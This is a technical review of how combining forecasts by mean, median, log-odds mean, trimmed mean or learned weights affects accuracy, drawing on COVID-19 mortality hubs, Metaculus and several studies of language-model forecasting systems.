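In the states with the fewest deaths, the median's score was less than half the mean's, even though Taylor and Taylor had left out the forecasts that the Hub's checks rejected. Dropping 10% of the forecasts from each end achieved only a fifth of the median's improvement over the mean, while dropping 20% achieved almost nine tenths. Dropping 10% may have helped so little because several forecasts were often wrong in the same direction, or because 10% of a small pool rounds down to zero forecasts.

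The mean did best in the last column. The combined forecasts for these places were generally too low under every rule, and the mean was among the best calibrated. High outliers probably helped the mean by partly offsetting an underestimate that most teams shared. But this group has only five series, and the national total includes the other four, so it is much weaker evidence than the results for the 47 other states.

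The ranking also changed over time. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (Taylor and Taylor, 2023) extended the data to January 2021. The median was very useful in the early weeks, but the mean was better afterwards. Once the teams had a track record, weighting their forecasts in inverse proportion to their past scores worked best.

Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, tested the rules over a still longer period, about eighteen months ending in January 2022. Across all the intervals, the median was again better than the mean, by 7% for new weekly deaths and 43% for cumulative deaths. For the 95% intervals alone, the median was 65% better than the mean for cumulative deaths, but inverse-score weights did best for weekly deaths, at almost 12% better than the mean.

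The larger gain for cumulative deaths makes sense because sound forecasts of a running total are close together. Suppose a state has had 5,000 deaths and will probably have about 50 more next week. Sound forecasts will be near 5,050, but a model that starts from a total 10% too high will be off by about 500. Sound forecasts of new weekly deaths vary more in proportion to their size, so using the median helps less.

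The Hub's checks rejected a forecast of cumulative deaths as too high only if it exceeded the state's population, so very large errors could pass. Restricting the pool to compartmental models, which simulate how people move between being susceptible, infected and recovered, improved every rule except the median. The median had apparently already limited most of the damage from the other models.

### The European results

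The mean also scored worse than the median in Ray and colleagues' test on 32 European countries, by an average of about 666 points for deaths. Combinations weighted by past accuracy did worse than the plain median for both cases and deaths. Many European teams covered only a few countries, so selecting the ten best models often left only a few forecasts for a given country.

*The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) found much less difference between the rules in the same European project. It tested many groups of models on forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France from March 2021 to March 2022. The mean and the median gave very similar results. Most of the improvement came from going from two models to four, and adding more models brought smaller gains.

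The two findings are compatible, because the median has little advantage over the mean when no forecasts are badly wrong. Becker and colleagues chose the countries with the most forecasts and included only models that had submitted forecasts for at least half of the period. They note that none of their models was clearly poor.

Selecting or weighting the models with the best recent scores did not consistently improve the forecasts either. Becker and colleagues therefore advise organisers to collect about four to six models and take their unweighted median. Their results support the number of models and the equal weights more strongly than the use of the median instead of the mean.

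*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* combined six forecasts of Polish deaths in November 2020. One of them predicted a new surge, which made the mean noticeably higher than the median. But in small pools, taking the median separately at each quantile can produce a distribution with an odd shape, since different models may be in the middle at different quantiles. A yes/no forecast is a single probability, so it doesn't have this problem.

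### Yes/no questions about world events

For probabilities, the main alternative to the mean has been the log-odds mean rather than the median. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, combined forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The log-odds mean had a better Brier score than either the mean or the median, and extremizing it improved the score further. Although many people took part, the result rests on only 69 outcomes.

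The rules may differ little when nobody gives an extreme probability. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, eleven groups of four people answered 100 general knowledge questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. The mean and the log-odds mean performed about equally well.

Metaculus provides a larger test. On 856 resolved yes/no questions, the Brier score was 0.116 for the log-odds mean, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. All three gave more weight to people who had updated their forecasts recently. A nearly identical set of 847 questions also shows the scores with equal weights:

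| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log score, equal weights | Log score, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Log-odds mean, extremized by a factor of 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.430 | 0.386 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the mean by 0.016, compared with 0.004 from switching to the median. It also reduced the median's advantage over the mean to 0.001. The advantage probably shrank because many outliers were old forecasts that people had not updated after the news changed, and these now counted for less.

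The remaining difference of 0.001 could easily be due to chance. If the median and the mean typically differ by four percentage points on a question, the standard error of the difference between their Brier scores over 856 questions is also about 0.001. The log-odds mean's advantage of 0.006 over the mean is harder to explain by chance.

Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the weighted Brier score but clearly worsened the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Metaculus's own formula, which also used forecasters' track records, scored 0.110 on the questions where it was available. It later lost its lead, so the gain from using track records may not be stable.

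The log-odds mean beat both the mean and the median on the geopolitical questions and on Metaculus, even though it gives extreme probabilities more influence than the mean does. This suggests that confident forecasters often had good reasons for their confidence. These results do not show that the log-odds mean is safe with faulty data. The Metaculus comparison used probabilities between 1% and 99%, and half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. With 78 equally weighted forecasters, one person can change the combined odds by at most about 12%.

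### Why the gain is large for deaths and small for probabilities

The main reason is that a forecast of deaths can be wrong by almost any amount, while a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. Suppose that one week 19 teams forecast 400 deaths and a software error makes the twentieth forecast 100,000. The mean is 5,380 and the median is 400. If the mean and the median both normally miss by 60 deaths, one such week in fifty raises the mean's average error to about 160 and leaves the median's at 60.

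Now suppose the same teams estimate the probability of more than 1,000 deaths. The 19 sound teams give 0 and the faulty one gives 1, so the mean is 0.05. If there are fewer than 1,000 deaths, the mean's Brier score is 0.0025. Averaged over fifty questions, the software error adds only 0.00005 to the mean's Brier score, whereas it more than doubles the mean's average error when the teams forecast the number of deaths.

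The median can be much better than the mean on yes/no questions when a large minority of forecasters makes the same gross error. If a third of the teams had given a probability of 1 to an event that didn't happen, as might have occurred with a yes/no question in Ohio, and the rest had given 0, the mean would have been 0.33 and its Brier score 0.11. The median and its Brier score would both have been 0.

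Part of the median's advantage in the COVID-19 studies may also come from their use of the weighted interval score. At the middle quantile, this score measures absolute error, which tends to favour the median, whereas the Brier score measures squared error, which tends to favour the mean.

The Metaculus pools were large, so no single forecaster could move the mean much, and the results probably understate how much an outlier can matter in a small pool. Even in a pool of five, though, one faulty model can add at most 0.04 to the mean's expected Brier score if the mean would otherwise have equalled the true probability.

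## Comparisons on language-model forecasts

In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of twelve language models' estimates on 31 questions and found that its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the combined forecast of 925 people. That same year, Halawi and colleagues used a trimmed mean to combine several forecasts from a system that searched the news. Later studies compared the rules directly and found that the choice made almost no difference when combining repeated runs of one system. It mattered more when combining different models. In a test of fifteen, the plain mean beat the median, apparently because the models were overconfident.

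### Repeated runs of one system

The *AIA Forecaster* researchers ran their search-equipped system ten times on each of 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Trimmed mean, one per side | 0.1142 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |

All three rules improved on a single run by about 0.004, but the differences between them are too small to rank them. The gain from averaging implies that the runs had a standard deviation of about 0.07 on a typical question. If they scattered normally, the median and the mean would typically differ by about 0.013. The standard error of the difference between their Brier scores would then be about

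2 × 0.013 × √0.114 / √498 = 0.0004

which is twice the observed difference between them. With normal scatter, the median should in fact be slightly worse than the mean, by about 0.0002. It would take nearly 8,000 questions to detect such a small difference reliably.

Even this calculation assumes that both rules are tested on the same questions. Murphy analysed the scores of single runs from twelve versions of a forecasting system on 400 questions. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variance, and differences between versions for only 2.7%. If two rules are tested on different questions, differences in difficulty can easily hide any difference between the rules.

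Using the median improved people's forecasts much more than the AI system's. ForecastBench had also put the same 498 questions to the general public, who gave an average of 49 answers per question, and to superforecasters, who gave an average of eight. Replacing the mean with the median improved the public's Brier score from 0.1586 to 0.1450 and the superforecasters' from 0.1123 to 0.1110. *AIA Forecaster* cites the argument that random errors bias the mean but not the median. If so, the median should help most where answers are noisiest, as they probably are in a public survey, while ten runs of one system rarely disagree enough for the choice to matter.

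The number of runs matters more than the rule used to combine them. If runs on the same question are independent, the variance of their mean falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of runs. Scores of 0.1182 for one run and 0.1140 for ten then imply that the mean of infinitely many runs would score about 0.1135. Three runs would score 0.1151, five 0.1145 and fifteen 0.1138, so five runs achieve 80% of the possible gain. Going from five to ten improves the score by another 0.0005, slightly more than the largest difference between the three rules. The researchers saw the same pattern on a larger set of 1,610 questions, where the score improved sharply up to five runs and only a little more up to fifteen.

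The log-odds mean, which had done best on Metaculus, has no clear advantage for repeated runs. *AIA Forecaster* tested it only with extremizing. When the log-odds of each combined forecast were multiplied by √3, the log-odds mean scored 0.1085 and the plain mean 0.1076.

Murphy compared averaging log-odds with averaging probabilities on up to five runs of a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without giving it market prices or base rates. The 400 questions produced 791 outcomes because some covered several dates. He reports a small gain from averaging log-odds, but says in an appendix that it did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. He still used log-odds averaging when he compared his system with its competitors, and he calls this preference empirical rather than formal.

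Murphy also tested whether disagreement between runs is a reason for caution. His rule multiplies the average log-odds by

α = max(f, 1 − c × s)

where s is the standard deviation of the runs' log-odds, c sets how strongly disagreement counts, and f is the lowest value α can take. The five interest-rate estimates from the first example, which run from 0.50 to 0.97, have s = 1.29. With c = 0.2 and a low enough f, α is 0.74 and the forecast falls from 0.816 to 0.751. When Murphy chose c and f by testing them on held-out questions, the best choice was α = 1, which means no adjustment at all. In his data, disagreement between runs was not a sign that the combined forecast was too confident.

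Improving individual runs can improve accuracy far more than changing how they are combined. Murphy's system keeps a running summary of its evidence and current probability estimate. On market questions, this summary cut the average standard deviation between runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.094 to 0.030. With runs this consistent, using the median of five instead of the mean would add less than 0.0001 to the variance. The Brier score of the mean of five runs improved from about 0.045 to 0.025.

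Steadier runs explain only a small part of that improvement, because averaging five runs had already removed most of the random variation. The lower variance accounts for about (0.094² − 0.030²)/5 = 0.0016 of the 0.020, so the rest must have come from a reduction in the error shared across runs. Gemini 3 Flash also improved on market questions, but GPT-5.4 showed no clear gain.

### Supervising models

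A system can pass the runs to another language model instead of applying a formula. That model reads the reasoning in each run and gives a single probability. *AIA Forecaster* tested three such supervisor models, each reading ten runs.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor that picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor that writes its own forecast, without search | 0.1168 |
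| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor that searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

Both supervisors that could not search did worse than the mean. The one that wrote its own forecast, a method from Halawi and colleagues' paper, lost two thirds of the gain from averaging. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it tended to put too much weight on outliers.

The third supervisor identifies where the ten runs differ, for example on how often similar events have happened, and searches for evidence that could resolve those differences. It then gives a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast only if confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean.

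Because the outcome is always 0 or 1, the most accurate of the ten runs is always the highest or the lowest. The mean, median and trimmed mean stay within the range of the runs, so they can never be more accurate than all ten. The supervisor with search can go outside that range, and on 3.8% of the questions its forecast was more accurate than all ten runs. The supervisor without search did so on 0.6%.

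The supervisor's lead over the mean is still small, at 0.0015. The reported score for a single run is 0.1182 in one comparison and 0.1199 in another, a gap of 0.0017 that probably reflects different random choices of run. Comparing the supervisor and the mean on the same ten runs would be less noisy, but 0.0015 is weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

The lead may also disappear once the forecasts are recalibrated. The reported score is 0.1076 both for the mean of ten runs after Platt scaling and for the complete system, which uses a supervisor as well as Platt scaling. If both labels are accurate, the supervisor did not improve the final score on these questions.

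Murphy tried a similar supervisor in preliminary tests, giving it the runs' reasoning but not their probabilities, and letting it search. It did worse than the plain mean, though he published no scores. One possible reason is that the supervisor may not have fallen back on the mean when it was unsure, since his description mentions no such rule. A supervisor that changes every forecast has many more chances to make a good average worse.

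### Fifteen models without search

Different models disagree more than repeated runs of one model do, so the choice of rule can matter more. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, published in July 2026, Igor Douven put questions from the play-money prediction market Manifold to ten cloud models and five small models that ran on a local computer. The models had to answer without searching.

Some questions had closed before the models' training ended, so a model might simply have remembered the outcome. Ten of the eleven models with such questions were at least five percentage points more accurate on them than on later ones, and the eleventh was exactly five points more accurate. Douven therefore based the main comparison on 94 questions that closed after every model's training cutoff. On these, the mean of all fifteen models scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. The order was the same for the cloud models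 and the local models separately, and on the original set of 208 questions, which includes 48 of the 94:

| Rule | Cloud models, 94 questions | Local models, 94 questions | Cloud models, 208 questions | Local models, 208 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.312 | 0.340 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Median | 0.343 | 0.354 | 0.275 | 0.368 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.360 | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.399 |

Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, better than every score in the table. A rule can therefore improve its score on these questions just by staying closer to one half, whether or not it captures any signal. This points to a different explanation for the mean's advantage over the median from Douven's suggestion that the mean captures more signal when the models' estimates vary continuously rather than cluster at the extremes.

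The mean of all fifteen models showed no sign of skill on the 94 questions, with an AUC of 0.498. The AUC is the chance that a rule gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. With 44 events that happened and 50 that did not, the standard error is about 0.06. The mean may have had a little skill that the test missed, but skill can hardly explain its lead over the median.

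If forecasts contain no information and about half of the events happen, the expected Brier score exceeds 0.25 by the forecasts' average squared distance from one half. The mean's score of 0.313 then corresponds to forecasts that are typically 0.25 away from one half, and the median's score of 0.343 to forecasts that are typically 0.30 away. Moving every median forecast 18% of the way towards one half would have matched the mean's score.

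Suppose nine models give 0.9 and six give 0.2 for an event whose true probability is 0.5. The mean is 0.62, with an expected Brier score of 0.264, and the median is 0.9, with an expected score of 0.41. The mean scores better because the disagreement pulls it towards 0.5, not because any of the fifteen forecasts is informative. The log-odds mean is more extreme and comes last in all four columns, which fits the same explanation.

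The results on the 208 questions are harder to interpret because some models' forecasts were informative there (Gemini Pro's had an AUC of 0.693), partly because the models had been exposed to the outcomes. The mean may have preserved more of that information than the median did, and Brier scores alone cannot separate this effect from the benefit of being less extreme. A fair test would compare recalibrated forecasts or the AUCs of the combination rules.

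These results apply to models that know little about the events they are forecasting. On the 208 questions, the mean of the fifteen models scored 0.266, while Manifold's prices at the latest training cutoff scored 0.132. Models that can search may be much less overconfident, and the mean would then lose much of this advantage.

### What the trained aggregators gained

Douven also trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to combine the fifteen estimates. The regression gives each model a weight, and the neural network can also learn more complicated patterns. Douven trained both on 160 earlier questions and tested them on the 94 later ones.

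| Method | Brier score | AUC | Correct side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.313 | 0.498 | 51% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.657 | 61% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.633 | 57% |

The regression's Brier score was 23% better than the mean's, but most of that gain required no knowledge of which model to trust. Always answering 0.5 would have achieved 0.063 of the 0.072 improvement. The remaining 0.009 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.015 if the regression's forecasts typically lie 0.15 from 0.5. The regression was closer to the outcome than the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, but it did better overall because it avoided some of the mean's largest errors.

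The AUCs provide better evidence that the programs learned something useful. They are more than two standard errors above 0.5, and moving every forecast towards one half would not have changed them, because the ranking of the questions would have stayed the same. The neural network ranked the questions slightly better than the regression but scored worse than always answering 0.5, so it must have been overconfident.

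The regression gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights, so a higher estimate from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Negative weights can make sense when models share errors. If two models overestimate an event by the same amount, subtracting one estimate from the other cancels the shared error and leaves only their disagreement. A mean, median or trimmed mean cannot do this, because it never falls when an estimate rises. But with fifteen weights and only 160 questions, some of the signs may be due to chance. Douven leaves open whether the weights would stay the same with different training questions.

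To find out what the neural network had learned, Douven searched for simple formulas that imitate it. The simplest useful one took only two models:

1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is Gemini Pro's estimate minus Claude Haiku's

This formula scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, almost as well as the regression with all fifteen models. Douven takes this as a strong sign that the benefit comes from a few models whose errors complement each other. But d always lies between −1 and 1, so the formula can only give probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73. Much of its success must come from never giving extreme probabilities. The search also used 48 of the 94 questions, so the score is not a fully independent test.

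### Learned weights for pairs of models

Peng and colleagues had far more data for learning weights. In their September 2026 study, they sorted 70 forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups. All the forecasters in a group had answered the same set of at least 1,000 yes/no items. The researchers learned the weights on a random half of the items and tested them on the other half. They then asked how often a combination of two weaker forecasters could match the best single forecaster in the group.

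The learned linear rule gives each forecaster a weight of zero or more and caps the result at 1:

p = min(1, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂)

The learned log-odds rule applies such weights to the log-odds instead. Across the 1,121 weaker pairs, the results were:

| Rule | Brier score at least as good as the best model's | Brier score within 5% of the best model's | At least as good as both members | Calibration error at least as good as the best model's |
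|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear weights | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% | 68.9% |
| Learned log-odds weights | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% | 26.0% |
| Mean | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% | 24.2% |
| Log-odds mean | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% | 27.9% |

Learned linear weights beat the plain mean on 85% of the pairs. The plain mean and the log-odds mean did about equally well, each leading on two of the four measures. The researchers also tested rules designed to limit worst-case regret for two forecasters. Arieli and colleagues' rule, which gives more weight to estimates near 0 or 1, matched the best model for 4.3% of the pairs, and Chen and colleagues' formula, which multiplies the sum of the log-odds by a constant, matched it for 3.9%. These rules therefore brought no benefit on ordinary forecasting questions.

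The linear rule's weights need not sum to one, so it can raise or lower every forecast as well as give one model more weight than another. Its advantage therefore may not come only from giving more weight to the better forecaster. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a weight of 0.532 and GPT-4o with a weight of 0.133. With these weights, two forecasts of 0.60 combine to 0.40, and two forecasts of 1 combine to only 0.665.

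The published weights suggest that this rescaling accounts for much of the gain. In nine of the 16 groups, the weights of the best pair sum to between 0.66 and 0.80, which lowers the forecasts by 20% to 34% on average. The best pair matched or beat the best single model in eight of those nine groups. It did so in only three of the other seven, where the weights sum to between 0.99 and 1.06 and there is almost no rescaling. All five groups that the researchers single out for the clearest gains are among the nine.

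The comparison between the two learned rules supports the same conclusion. Both learn two weights per pair, but only the linear rule can turn two forecasts above one half into a combined forecast below it. The log-odds rule can move forecasts towards or away from one half, but not across it. The linear rule matched the best model almost four times as often as the log-odds rule. In one group of older models, it succeeded with 27 of 28 pairs, while the log-odds rule succeeded with two. Both rules should have gained about as much if the main benefit came from knowing which forecaster to trust.

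Lowering every forecast makes sense if the models overestimate the probability of yes, as the three models in Spiro's study did. It may especially suit ForecastBench, because many of its items ask about combinations of two events. When four items ask whether both events will happen, only the first, only the second, or neither, exactly one of the answers is yes. The seven groups with weights summing to about 1 consist mainly of newer models, which may need less of this correction. An operator should therefore not reuse one study's weights for another set of models or questions.

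Peng and colleagues tested whether rescaling could explain the whole gain. They applied Platt scaling to each weaker forecaster on its own and compared the best rescaled forecaster with the best pair. The rescaled forecaster matched the group's best model in seven of the 16 groups, while the pair did so in 11. The rescaled forecaster matched the pair in only two groups.

This is good evidence that combining two forecasters adds something beyond rescaling one, but the test favours the pairs. A group with 17 weaker forecasters contains 136 pairs, and the researchers picked the best pair after seeing the test scores, so the pairs had many more chances to score well by luck. The test also doesn't show that the two weights need to differ. Showing that would require comparing the learned weights with the plain mean multiplied by a single learned factor.

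The random division of the items is a smaller concern. Two items from the same question, such as rain in both cities and rain in only one, could fall into different halves, so the test half was not entirely new. For separate analyses of politics and finance, the researchers kept all the items of a question together. The linear rule still matched the best model with 22% of the politics pairs and 82% of the finance pairs.

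The difference between the two subjects fits the pattern in Douven's data. The best single models had Brier scores between 0.075 and 0.111 in politics and between 0.210 and 0.247 in finance, where they did hardly better than always answering 0.5. Learned weights help most where even the best model has little information, because there is more miscalibration to correct and the best model is easier to beat.

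### Larger pools

Peng and colleagues also tested pools of three, four and five forecasters, with the median as one of the rules. They show the median's results only in a chart, but report that the fixed rules, including the mean and the median, did not generally improve as the pools grew, and that some became worse. The learned linear rule found a pool that matched the best model in 11 groups with two forecasters, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

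This is compatible with the finding that averaging more runs of one system always helps on average. Extra runs are all equally good, whereas a third or fourth model added to a pair may be less accurate than the first two or make much the same errors. The researchers also reported the best pool of each size, and the best pair already leaves out the weaker models.

### Combining a system with the market price

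*AIA Forecaster* learned weights for a different pair, its own system and the price on a prediction market. Here the weights had to sum to one, so they could not rescale the forecasts. The first test used 1,610 questions, drawn from 322 markets on politics, economics and technology at five dates each. The system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. Weighting the system 0.33 and the price 0.67 gave a score of 0.106, better than either alone.

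The less accurate forecaster was useful because its errors were different, but the exact weights hardly mattered. For two forecasts with weights w and 1 − w, Krogh and Vedelsby's formula gives a combined Brier score of

w × (first score) + (1 − w) × (second score) − w(1 − w)D

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. The reported scores imply that D is about 0.044. With equal weights, the combination would therefore have scored about 0.107, only 0.001 worse than with the learned ones.

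On a second set of only 76 market questions, combining the system's forecast with the market price using learned weights gave a worse score than the system alone. The system scored 0.075, the market price 0.097 and the combination 0.079. The researchers estimated the weights for each question from the other 75. The estimated weight on the system was 0.87, but with so few questions the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.00. By the same formula, the plain average of the two forecasts would also have scored about 0.079.
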